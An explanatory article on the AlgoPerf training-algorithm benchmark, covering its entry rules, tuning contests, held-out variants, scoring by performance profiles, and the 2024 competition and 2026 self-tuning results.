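
### What an entrant may change

An entry consists of code that updates the weights, sets up the optimizer and its learning rate schedule, selects the training data, and chooses a batch size for each task. The benchmark's own code does everything else, including building the network, preparing the data and timing the run. An entrant therefore can't improve the network and credit the gain to the optimizer. Separating those two sources of improvement is the main difficulty in interpreting the NanoGPT speedrun's records.

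The border between model and training algorithm isn't always obvious. As a rule of thumb, Dahl and colleagues count anything applicable to a generic task as part of the training algorithm. Regularization needed care because some optimizers regularize a network by themselves. Entrants may add weight decay. If the model already uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, they may also adjust its strength. They can't add new dropout layers or new ways of altering the training images. These rules let entrants correct for an optimizer's tendency to overfit, so a rival can't beat an older method just because the older method had too little regularization.

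Batch size is the only setting an entrant may fix separately for each task. Optimizers need different amounts of memory, and a single batch size could leave much of the machine unused or exceed its memory. Most entrants will probably choose batches near the largest that fit, so the results provide little evidence about much smaller or larger ones.

The restrictions exclude some legitimate methods too. K-FAC, for example, needs detailed information about how a network's layers connect, which the benchmark doesn't provide.

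### The ban on recognising a task

An entry could cheat without changing the model. It could identify a network such as ResNet-50 from its layer sizes and load settings that someone had found in advance. It would appear to need no tuning, but it would be useless on a new network.

The rules prohibit any behaviour that depends on identifying a specific task, but they allow code that responds to general features. An entry may use one update rule for convolutional layers and another for fully connected ones, or switch to a slower method that saves memory when a layer is very large. It may also include a single default setting found through a compute-intensive search, because that setting has to work on all eight tasks. Developers can also enter learned optimizers if they disclose the tasks used for meta-training.

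For borderline submissions, Dahl and colleagues ask whether the code would do something reasonable on an unseen task without further engineering work. They leave the final decision to a jury because no list of rules could cover every trick. MLCommons keeps the rules, documentation and benchmark code in a public repository, so outsiders can inspect how the tests work.

### Two ways of counting tuning

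AlgoPerf has two separate contests, which treat tuning differently.

| | External tuning | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Settings tried per task | 20 | 1 |
| Who chooses the values | Random draws from the entrant's search space or list | The algorithm itself |
| Time spent on tuning | Not counted | Counted |
| Time limit | As in the first table | Three times as long |
| Repeats | 5 | 5 |

In the external-tuning contest, an entrant supplies one search space for all eight tasks. For each task, the organisers draw 20 settings from it and keep the fastest. They repeat the search five times with new draws and take the median, which estimates what a typical user would get. The rule simulates tuning by a group with enough machines to try 20 settings at once.

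The self-tuning rules imitate the situation of a user with one machine, so an entry gets no separate trials. It can use the same settings on every task or adjust them during training, but any time it spends experimenting counts towards its result.

Both contests make the tuning procedure part of the entry, so nobody can report the result of a search over 1,000 settings as the optimizer's speed, or give a rival a search space full of useless values. An optimizer that works well only in a narrow range of settings will also score badly if that range differs between tasks.

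The external contest still had a weakness. Entrants could submit a fixed list of 20 settings instead of a search space, and with only eight tasks, the list could include the best known setting for each one. Kasimbeg and colleagues reduced the number of settings from 20 to 5 before the competition, partly for this reason and partly to save computing time.

### Held-out variants

Dahl and colleagues originally guarded against such lists by designing three variants of each workload, 24 in all. Entrants could see all of them, but the organisers would randomly select one per workload only after everyone had submitted their final code.

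A variant could only lower an entry's score. If an entry missed the target on the selected variant, or took more than four times as long as the fastest entry, it lost its credit for the original task. Dahl and colleagues kept the main speed measurements on the original tasks because they considered those tasks more relevant in practice.

They looked for variants with three properties:

- **Realistic.** The change should be something a researcher might try, or at least cause a kind of training difficulty that occurs in practice.
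- **Trainable.** Some standard method should reach a reasonable score within the original time limit, roughly within 10% of the original score.
- **Distinct.** The best hyperparameters should differ from those for the original task. Otherwise a list made for the original would work on the variant too.

To test whether a variant was distinct, they ran the same 200 NAdamW settings on it as on the original. They took the setting that was best on the original and counted how many of the others beat it on the variant. Then they did the reverse, taking the variant's best setting and counting how many beat it on the original. Distinctness was the smaller of the two numbers:

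distinctness = min(rank of the original's best setting on the variant, rank of the variant's best setting on the original)

A rank of 0 means that no other setting did better. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Change | Original's best setting, rank on variant | Variant's best setting, rank on original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Normalization moved between the blocks | 76 | 23 |
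| Translation | Attention temperature raised from 1 to 4 | 74 | 32 |
| DeepSpeech | Tanh activation instead of ReLU | 32 | 9 |
| Molecular properties | SiLU activation instead of ReLU | 28 | 3 |
| Click prediction | Larger starting values for the embeddings | 3 | 16 |
| Vision Transformer | Gated units added | 0 | 0 |

The molecular task shows why the test has to run in both directions. The original's best setting did badly on the variant that uses the SiLU activation, a smoother replacement for ReLU, reaching a precision of 0.258 when 0.288 was possible. But the variant's best setting reached 0.276 on the original, close to the best score of 0.280, so an entrant could use it for both. Testing only the original's best setting on the variant would have missed this.

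Attention temperature multiplies the scores that determine how much weight a Transformer gives each word, so a higher value concentrates the weight on fewer words. Few people would raise it deliberately, but doing so causes instability like that in much larger Transformers. At a temperature of 4, the setting that had previously been best for translation failed completely, with a BLEU score of 0, while another setting reached 30.3. The variant therefore tests for a problem of large models without training one.

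### Why good variants were hard to make

Dahl and colleagues first tried to generate variants automatically. For the molecular task, they randomly changed the number and width of the layers, the activation function and other details, producing 60 networks. They trained each network with 100 settings, for 6,000 runs. Only 16 networks came within 10% of the original target, and on nearly all of those, the original task's best settings still worked about as well as any others, so they designed the variants by hand instead.

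It was easy to make a task harder for NAdamW, but the best settings often stayed the same. Adding noise to the labels or distorting the training data more strongly usually hurt the score without changing the best learning rate. Changing the balance between a layer's output and the shortcut connection around it affected the score a lot, sometimes improving it, but didn't change the best learning rate either. A different batch size would probably have changed the best settings, but entrants choose the batch size themselves.

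The final variants only partly met the three requirements. In at least four of the 24 cases, the same NAdamW setting was best on both the original and the variant. For some of these, Dahl and colleagues relied on a simpler test that varied only the learning rate. Two of the DeepSpeech variants also had error rates about 15% above the original's, outside the rough 10% limit.

The distinctness test used only NAdamW, so a variant that challenges that optimizer may be redundant for another. Nobody checked whether the three variants of a task differed from each other, so one setting might work for all of them. The variants were a reasonable check against entries that work only on the exact original networks, but a much weaker test than new tasks would have been.

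### From eight times to one score

AlgoPerf uses performance profiles instead of average speedups because an average could reward a method for a huge gain on one task. For example, a method that is 16 times as fast as the baseline on one of eight tasks and equally fast on the others would have an average speedup of 2.9×, although most users would see no benefit.

For each task, divide an entry's time by the fastest entry's time to get its ratio, r. The fastest entry has a ratio of 1, and one that takes twice as long has a ratio of 2. An entry that misses the target has an infinite ratio. The performance profile ρ(τ) is the share of tasks on which the ratio is at most τ. The score is the area under this curve from 1 to 4, divided by 3 so that the highest possible score is 1:

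score = (1/3) ∫₁⁴ ρ(τ) dτ

The integral reduces to simple arithmetic. A task with ratio r counts towards the curve only from τ = r onwards, so it adds an area of 4 − r before averaging. After division by 3, its contribution is

(4 − r) / 3 if r is at most 4, and 0 otherwise

The final score is the average contribution over all tasks. With four tasks, for example:

| Ratios | Contributions | Score |
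|---|---|---|
| 1, and three missed targets | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.250 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.667, 1, 1, 1 | 0.917 |
| 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.933 each | 0.933 |

The score therefore rewards reliability so heavily that a method that is never the fastest can beat one that wins three tasks out of four. With eight tasks, an entry that is fastest on seven but misses the target on the eighth scores 0.875, the same as an entry that reaches every target but always takes 1.375 times as long as the fastest entry.

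The cutoff of 4 is somewhat arbitrary. Dahl and colleagues argue that if a specialised method is more than four times as fast on some task, people will probably use it for that task, so a general method should get no credit there. They expect most reasonable cutoffs to give similar rankings of the best entries.

A more serious complication is that each score depends on the other entries. In this invented example with two tasks, the arrival of C reverses the order of A and B, although their own times don't change:

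| Entry | Time on task 1 | Time on task 2 | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 0.833 | 0.583 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 0.917 | 0.542 |
| C | 4 | Missed target | – | 0.500 |

C is so fast on the first task that B gets almost no credit there. Because scores depend on how fast the other entries are, scores from different years are not comparable. Dahl and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the raw times alongside the scores, and measure long-term progress by the geometric mean of the best entry's times.

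### The 2023 baselines

Before inviting entries, Dahl and colleagues tested eight optimizers under the external-tuning rules, trying 20 settings per search. They based the search spaces on earlier searches of 200 settings each. The table shows the versions in which they also tuned momentum.

| Optimizer | Targets reached in time, out of 8 | Score by time | Score by steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 7 | 0.850 | 0.830 |
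| AdamW | 5 | 0.600 | 0.596 |
| LAMB | 2 | 0.249 | 0.248 |
| Adafactor | 2 | 0.236 | 0.476 |
| SAM | 1 | 0.120 | 0.732 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy-ball momentum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distributed Shampoo | Not measured | Not measured | 0.854 |

No optimizer reached every target. NAdamW missed only ResNet-50. When Dahl and colleagues counted steps, Distributed Shampoo, a version of Shampoo that splits its calculations among several processors, reached seven targets and missed click prediction. But its steps typically took 1.5 to 2 times as long, and memory problems prevented a full test on the official machine.

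The official times are partly estimates, because most of the training ran on Google's own chips and Dahl and colleagues calculated the times from shorter runs on the V100 server. They also didn't test the baselines on the held-out variants. Since the search spaces came from experiments on the same eight tasks, the baselines' scores may be somewhat better than they would be on new tasks.

The zeros for the two momentum methods are surprising, because these methods had set the targets on three tasks. But they were tuned more when the targets were set than when they were scored. The best learning rate for Nesterov momentum was 0.029 on medical scans and 2.49 on molecules, about 87 times as high. NAdamW's best rates varied only about sixfold across the five tasks where it set the target. A search space that covers every task is therefore much wider for Nesterov momentum, and 20 random draws will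 often miss the settings that work on a given task. When Dahl and colleagues replaced the search spaces with lists of 20 settings that had worked before, both momentum methods reached two targets and scored about 0.23.

NAdamW's lead over AdamW also depended on the search space. With momentum fixed at its usual value, NAdamW scored 0.600, almost the same as AdamW. This version of NAdamW did reach the ResNet-50 target, about half an hour before the limit, but missed the targets for medical scans, molecules and the Conformer.

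## What did AlgoPerf's results show, and is the benchmark itself hard enough?

AlgoPerf's targets have proved hard to reach. MLCommons held the first competition in 2024 and published results from a revised version in 2026, and no entry reached every target in either round. But one of the 2024 held-out tasks was far too easy, and in the revised version an entry's choice of software library largely determined which of the longest tasks it could complete.

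### The 2024 competition

MLCommons received 18 entries from 10 teams and could score 15 of them. In the external-tuning contest, where teams could try five settings per task for each entry, five entries beat the NAdamW baseline. The table shows the percentage of the time limit that the top three and the baseline needed.

| Task | Distributed Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW | Generalized Adam | NAdamW baseline |
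|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | 65 | 67 | 83 | 94 |
| Medical scans | 15 | 13 | 18 | 23 |
| ResNet-50 | Missed | Missed | 97 | Missed |
| Vision Transformer | 43 | 57 | 84 | 91 |
| Conformer | 78 | 92 | Missed | 90 |
| DeepSpeech | 62 | 78 | 68 | 65 |
| Molecular properties | 18 | 29 (no credit) | 31 (no credit) | 42 (no credit) |
| Translation | 80 | 33 | 63 | 86 |
| Score, from 0 to 1 | 0.778 | 0.708 | 0.638 | 0.571 |

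Schedule-Free AdamW replaces the usual decline in the learning rate with a running average of the weights. It computes each gradient at a point between that average and the latest weights, and uses the average as the finished network. The user therefore doesn't have to choose the run's length in advance.

Kasimbeg and colleagues report that Distributed Shampoo was about 28% faster than the baseline, meaning that it took 28% less time, a speedup of 1.39×. This figure is a geometric mean over the eight tasks, with a missed target counted as if it had been reached exactly at the time limit. Counting misses this way favors unreliable methods. CASPR Adaptive, another matrix-based optimizer, received credit on only four tasks and came eighth by score, but it had the third-highest average speedup.

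In the self-tuning contest, which allows no separate trials, Schedule-Free AdamW took about 8% less time than the baseline and was the only entry to beat it. Another entry tried three NAdamW settings one after the other, all counted toward its training time, and took almost twice as long as the baseline on average. Two learned optimizers from Abhinav Moudgil, who later worked on Celo2, had been meta-trained on small tasks and scored 0.14 and 0.09. Both missed the ResNet-50, Vision Transformer and Conformer targets.

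### How secure was Shampoo's first place?

Five entries were each fastest on at least one task. Distributed Shampoo was fastest on two, and on translation it took more than twice as long as Schedule-Free AdamW. Distributed Shampoo won because it was reasonably fast on almost every task, which is what the scoring formula is meant to reward.

Its lead over Schedule-Free AdamW depended heavily on one held-out variant, an altered molecular task. CASPR Adaptive finished that variant in 12% of the time limit. Under the rules, any entry that took more than four times as long lost credit for the original task too. Schedule-Free AdamW needed 61%, so it lost credit, as did the baseline and three other entries.

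*The Results of the Inaugural AlgoPerf Competition* (Schneider, 2025) reports that without the held-out variants, Distributed Shampoo would have scored 0.778 and Schedule-Free AdamW 0.774. If the organisers had dropped the molecular task, Schedule-Free AdamW would have won by 0.81 to 0.77. Dropping any other single task leaves Distributed Shampoo first. The competition is good evidence that both methods beat a tuned NAdamW, but weak evidence about which of the two is better.

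ResNet-50 was the hardest task. An entry received credit only if it reached the target in at least three of its five repeats, and only Generalized Adam did. Distributed Shampoo, the baseline and one other entry reached the target at least once and narrowly missed it in their other repeats. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that the search used to set the target may have worked unusually well on this well-studied task.

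The type of optimizer may also have mattered, because the ResNet-50 target was set using ordinary momentum, and Generalized Adam's search space included settings that turn it into SGD with momentum.

### Why some targets became looser

The organisers loosened four of the competition's eight targets from those published in 2023. They did so before the deadline for entries, and the 2026 version kept these changes.

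| Task | 2023 target | 2024 target | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction (loss) | 0.12365 | 0.12374 | Bug fix |
| Medical scans (similarity) | 0.7344 | 0.7237 | Bug fix |
| Conformer (words wrong) | 7.85% | 8.59% | Time limit cut from 28.3 to 17.0 hours |
| DeepSpeech (words wrong) | 11.62% | 11.99% | Time limit cut from 25.7 to 15.4 hours |

The organisers shortened the speech tasks to save computing time, and they describe the effect on the targets as slight. The new Conformer target allows about 9% more errors, which is more than a slight change, but entrants also had 40% less time to reach it. The task was still hard, since five of the eleven methods in the external contest, counting the baseline, missed the new target and the others needed 71% to 94% of the time limit.

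The medical scan target is more doubtful. AlgoPerf's *Change Log* (2024) dates the fix to 19 January and says it affected both the target and the calculation of the similarity score, so the old and new figures may not be comparable. However, the original time limit was certainly generous, since the baseline needed only 23% of it, and in 2026 all but one of the 13 entries reached the target.

### The held-out task that was far too easy

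After the deadline, the organisers drew six held-out variants at random, one for each dataset. For click prediction, they drew the network whose embeddings start with larger values. Seven methods that had needed 65% to 94% of the time limit on the original task reached the variant's target in 3% to 9%.

The main reason was the target, a loss of 0.1297, which is almost 5% above the original task's 0.1237. In 2023, the target for the same variant had been 0.1243. The change log lists a bug fix to the click-prediction variants on 4 March 2024 and final targets for all variants on 26 March, but no reason for the looser target.

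AlgoPerf's usual procedure bases a target on the best of several hundred runs, each lasting 75% of the time limit. It is hard to see how a run could reach such a target in 3% of the limit. Either something went wrong when the organisers set it, or the altered network's loss stops improving very early. In the external contest, no submission lost credit for the original task because of the variant.

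The other variants had more effect, though still a small one. Entries in the external contest lost credit for an original task seven times because of a held-out variant, five of them on the molecular task. Kasimbeg and colleagues concluded that the variants probably weren't worth the large amount of computing time and human effort they took, because they had little effect on the ranking. They proposed replacing all six with one or two new tasks.

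The 2026 scores use only the main tasks, so entrants know every task in advance, and the scores don't measure whether their settings work on new ones. The self-tuning rules reduce the risk that a setting suits only the known tasks, since a single setting has to work on all nine. But the developers of one 2026 entry chose its setting by searching on those same nine tasks, so a good score would be weak evidence that the setting works on others.

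### The 2026 results

Kasimbeg and colleagues call the new version AlgoPerf v1. It adds a language model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and replaces the eight V100 GPUs with four newer A100s. The published results cover 13 self-tuning entries, which had a time limit 1.5 times the external-tuning limit, down from three times in 2024.

| Rank | Entry | Software | Targets reached, out of 9 | Score | Rank with targets 10% easier |
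|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule-Free AdamW, new version | PyTorch | 6 | 0.568 | 3 |
| 2 | AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW | PyTorch | 6 | 0.519 | 7 |
| 3 | Schedule-Free AdamW, 2024 version | PyTorch | 5 | 0.467 | 5 |
| 4 | NAdamW baseline from 2024 | JAX | 5 | 0.451 | 8 |
| 5 | Schedule-Free AdamW, new version | JAX | 5 | 0.441 | 1 |
| 6 | Muon | PyTorch | 4 | 0.423 | 4 |
| 7 | Schedule-Free AdamW, 2024 version | JAX | 5 | 0.411 | 6 |
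| 8 | NAdamW | JAX | 4 | 0.384 | 12 |
| 9 | Cautious NAdamW | JAX | 4 | 0.314 | 11 |
| 10 | Muon | JAX | 3 | 0.285 | 9 |
| 11 | Lion | PyTorch | 4 | 0.278 | 10 |
| 12 | AdEMAMix | PyTorch | 3 | 0.246 | 2 |
| 13 | DiLoCo | JAX | 2 | 0.130 | 13 |

JAX is Google's counterpart to PyTorch. DiLoCo runs AdamW for a few dozen steps at a time, then makes one larger step with Nesterov momentum.

The winning version of Schedule-Free AdamW fixed a fault in how it handled networks with batch normalization. These networks store averages of their internal signals during training and use them to make predictions. The 2024 version collected the averages at one set of weights but evaluated the network at another. The winning version makes an extra pass through the network every third step to collect them at the weights used for evaluation. This made training on ResNet-50 stable, although the entry still missed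 the target.

The winner also missed the language modelling target, which 11 of the other 12 entries reached. Its lead over the NAdamW baseline is less impressive than it looks from the scores. On the four tasks where both reached the target, it took about 9% less time. If a missed target is counted as taking the full time limit, as in the 28% figure for Distributed Shampoo, the two took the same average time over all nine tasks. The JAX version of the winning method ranked just below the baseline.

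### Results that split by software

On four of the nine tasks, the entries that succeeded all used the same library.

| Task | JAX entries that reached the target, out of 7 | PyTorch entries, out of 6 | JAX, target 10% easier | PyTorch, target 10% easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Vision Transformer | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Conformer | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSpeech | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

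The optimizers are unlikely to explain such a clean split. The JAX and PyTorch versions of the new Schedule-Free AdamW have the same core settings, yet each step on DeepSpeech took more than five times as long in JAX, while each step on ResNet-50 took 2.4 times as long in PyTorch.

The organisers had dealt with a milder form of this problem before the 2024 competition. At one stage, AdamW needed 68% more time for click prediction in PyTorch than in JAX. The organisers reduced the gaps to 12% or less, mainly by using newer PyTorch features. They also had to match details such as the starting weights of linear layers, which differ by default between the two libraries.

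Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps have returned. On DeepSpeech, they had to disable a fast JAX routine because it calculated gradients incorrectly. They are still investigating the gaps on the image tasks. Speed may not explain the whole split in results, since some entries also differ in settings or batch size. But until the gaps close, comparisons between entries that use the same library are more reliable than the overall ranking.

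### The AdEMAMix entry that ran as AdamW

AdEMAMix phases in its slow running average of the gradients because old gradients are a poor guide early in training. The second-place entry set this phase-in to last 500,000 steps. The AlgoPerf tasks are designed for roughly 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the slow average never had much effect. Kasimbeg and colleagues therefore treat the entry as a well-tuned AdamW with a slightly different step size.

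Another entry phased in the slow average over 60% of each task's planned steps, so it tested the actual method. On language modelling, it reached the target in 27% of the time limit, compared with 38% for the entry that ran as AdamW, and needed about 31% fewer steps than that entry. But it reached only two other targets, for medical scans and molecular properties, and ranked twelfth.

Someone who tested AdEMAMix only on language modelling could truthfully report a speedup of about 1.4×. Semenov and colleagues also found that AdEMAMix did well on language models. Its low rank shows that this particular setting didn't carry over to other kinds of network, but AdEMAMix might do better on those networks with settings of its own.

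### Why Muon did better with separate tuning

Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 settings of each of four optimizers on all nine tasks to separate how well an optimizer can perform from how hard it is to tune. They scored each run by dividing the external-tuning time limit by the time to target, so a run that needs half the limit scores 2. If a run missed the target, they extended its curve to estimate when it would have reached it, and scored the run 0 if that estimate was more than twice the limit.

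They then averaged the scores over the nine tasks, first with the best setting for each task and then with the best single setting for all nine.

| Optimizer | Best setting for each task | Best single setting | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.973 | 0.927 | 47.0% |
| NAdamW | 1.509 | 0.989 | 65.5% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.403 | 0.583 | 41.5% |
| DiLoCo | 1.279 | 0.786 | 61.4% |

Muon was the fastest of the four optimizers when each task had its own hyperparameter settings, but slightly slower than NAdamW when all nine tasks had to share the same settings. The learning rate and momentum mattered most for nearly every optimizer, and their best values varied between tasks. Muon has more of these hyperparameters than NAdamW because it needs one learning rate for the weight matrices and another for the weights it leaves to an Adam-type method.

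The first column is more relevant to a developer who trains one kind of model and can tune the optimizer, while the second is more relevant to someone who wants to use one setting on many different networks. The self-tuning contest measures only how well one setting works across different networks, so Muon's sixth place doesn't contradict its better results on language models.

The exact figures call for some caution because one very fast result can dominate an ordinary average. For example, Muon's PyTorch entry reached the molecular target in about 17% of the external-tuning limit, which gives a score of about 6 on this scale. That is about a third of 17.8, the sum of all nine of Muon's best scores.

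The search spaces also differed, and a narrow range around good values makes any optimizer look easy to tune. DiLoCo had the fewest bad settings, with 1% of them scoring 0.2 or less on average, compared with 70% for NAdamW and 85% for AdEMAMix. But its inner learning rate varied only from 0.0003 to 0.001, while NAdamW's varied from 0.00001 to 0.005.

Muon's score also depended on how it was implemented. The usual version repeats its matrix calculations on every GPU, while the PyTorch entry divided them among the four GPUs. With that entry's settings, dividing the work raised the score from 0.383 to 0.423. Switching from the JAX entry's settings to the PyTorch entry's raised it more, from 0.314 to 0.423.

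Kasimbeg and colleagues also ranked the 13 entries by steps instead of seconds, and none moved by more than one place. This probably understates the effect of slow steps, because an entry that ran out of time received no credit in either ranking.

### What happens when the targets are easier?

An entry that narrowly misses a target gets the same credit as one that fails to train at all, so Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the ranking with easier targets. They loosened every target by a given percentage, raising it where lower scores are better (loss, perplexity and word error rate) and lowering it where higher scores are better, as with structural similarity and image classification accuracy.

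When the targets were 10% easier, Muon's PyTorch entry rose from sixth place to fourth, gaining the medical scan and Conformer targets. When they were 12% easier, it came first. The true AdEMAMix entry rose from twelfth to second because it now reached seven targets instead of three. The AdEMAMix entry that ran as AdamW fell from second to seventh.

These changes have two possible explanations. Muon and AdEMAMix may make fast early progress but struggle to gain the last few tenths of a point, in which case the strict targets penalise them fairly. Or they may be good methods whose single setting was slightly wrong for several tasks. The results with separate tuning support the second explanation for Muon, but they don't rule out the first.

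Kasimbeg and colleagues warn that loosening targets by the same percentage is much more lenient on some tasks than on others. Loosening them by 10% cut the NAdamW baseline's time on click prediction to about 5% of what it had been, but only to about 75% on language modelling. All but one of the 13 entries then reached the click-prediction target in 3% of the time limit, so the task no longer separated them. The 2024 held-out variant had the same weakness, with a target less than 5% looser than the original.

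On ResNet-50, the target fell from 77.4% accuracy to 69.7%, which is an error rate of 30.3%, much worse than the 24.7% in the original ResNet paper. The change still made the task more informative, because no entry had reached the strict target and six reached the easier one. But easing all nine targets by the same percentage makes some tasks far too easy. It would be fairer to ease each target until the baseline needed, say, 75% of its former time.

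The scores changed less than the ranks did. At 10%, the second- to fourth-place entries were within 0.026 of each other, so a small change in any target could reorder them. The rise of Muon and AdEMAMix is still notable, even though the exact ranks are unreliable.

### Can a target be too hard?

A target doesn't help compare methods if none of them reach it, or if all of them reach it at once. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025), which uses AlgoPerf's targets to test methods that need no tuning, points out that time to target is useful only if enough methods reach the target. In the 2026 results, no entry reached the ResNet-50 target, so a ninth of the score didn't separate any of the entries, and the highest possible score was 0.889.

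Generalized Adam reached the target in 2024 with five tries, so it is not impossible. The 2026 entries had only one setting each, and the time limit may also have been too short. In a 2025 issue listed in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / mlcommons/algorithmic-efficiency issues and pull requests*, a contributor objected that the planned self-tuning limit for ResNet-50 was half Schedule-Free AdamW's running time. The organisers later recalibrated the limits for the new GPUs, so the objection may not apply to the final limit.

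The organisers could extend the time limit or publish each entry's final error alongside its time. Publishing the error would require nothing extra and would show how close each entry came to the target.

### Model size, hardware and data loading

AlgoPerf's models are small by 2026 standards. The language modelling task allows a self-tuning entry 13.3 hours on four A100s. The GPUs could perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations in that time at half their peak speed. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the largest model this could train on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text has about 500 million weights.

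The benchmark therefore can't show whether a gain lasts in larger models. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of matrix-based optimizers fell from 1.4× to 1.1× as models grew from 100 million to 1.2 billion weights, and most of that range is beyond AlgoPerf's time limit. Each task also has only one model size, so the results can't show how a gain changes with size. The organisers responded to criticism of the task list by adding the language model, and they have suggested adding image-generation models too.

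All entries in a round run on the same type of machine, which keeps the comparison fair but makes the results specific to that machine. In 2024, four entries stopped with an error on click prediction before their first evaluation. Running out of memory is a common cause of such errors, and the V100s used that year had only 16 GB each. The A100s used now have 40 GB, so methods that need a lot of memory are more likely to run. Nobody has run the same set of entries on both machines to see how much the ranking changes.

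Slow data loading once hid the extra computation some optimizers need on click prediction, where SAM's second gradient added almost nothing to the running time. This seems to have improved, since in the 2026 results DiLoCo's steps on that task took 2.2 times as long as the baseline's and Muon's JAX steps took almost twice as long. On the molecular task, both had step times within 2% of the baseline's, which Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute to the network's own calculations taking up most of each step.

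The competition is also easier than real use because, as Kasimbeg and colleagues note, entrants know from the published targets and time limits what error to expect and how long to train. Someone with a new task has to find out both. The rules also dropped the separate test data, so a method could gain a little by suiting the validation examples.

### What the benchmark costs to run

Scoring the 2024 competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight V100 GPUs, or more than five and a half years on a single machine. An external-tuning entry took about 3,469 hours on average and a self-tuning entry about 1,847. Google provided the computing time. Few universities could afford to repeat the scoring, so it is hard for outsiders to check the results or test a method before entering it.

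The organisers have considerably reduced the computing time an entry needs by repeating each self-tuning run three times instead of five and shortening the time limits. Under the published limits, a self-tuning entry trains for at most about 330 hours on the new machine, plus time for evaluation. Three repeats are enough to detect large differences, but they give a less reliable median than five would on tasks such as DeepSpeech, where identical runs can end with quite different error rates.

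### Where the leaderboards stand

The external-tuning ranking is out of date. In 2025, the organisers of MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* began a rolling leaderboard that can add entries without a new competition, but in January 2026 the results page still showed the 2024 competition. The results that Kasimbeg and colleagues published later in 2026 cover only self-tuning. The AlgoPerf repository listed the baseline, Distributed Shampoo and two versions of Schedule-Free AdamW for external tuning, but without scores.

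In early 2025, Schneider asked for help testing SOAP, Muon and AdEMAMix. Muon and AdEMAMix now have self-tuning results, but SOAP does not, and neither does Distributed Shampoo on the new tasks. AlgoPerf also has not yet published a comparison of Muon and Distributed Shampoo in the contest that allows five tries per task, where Muon would be expected to do best.
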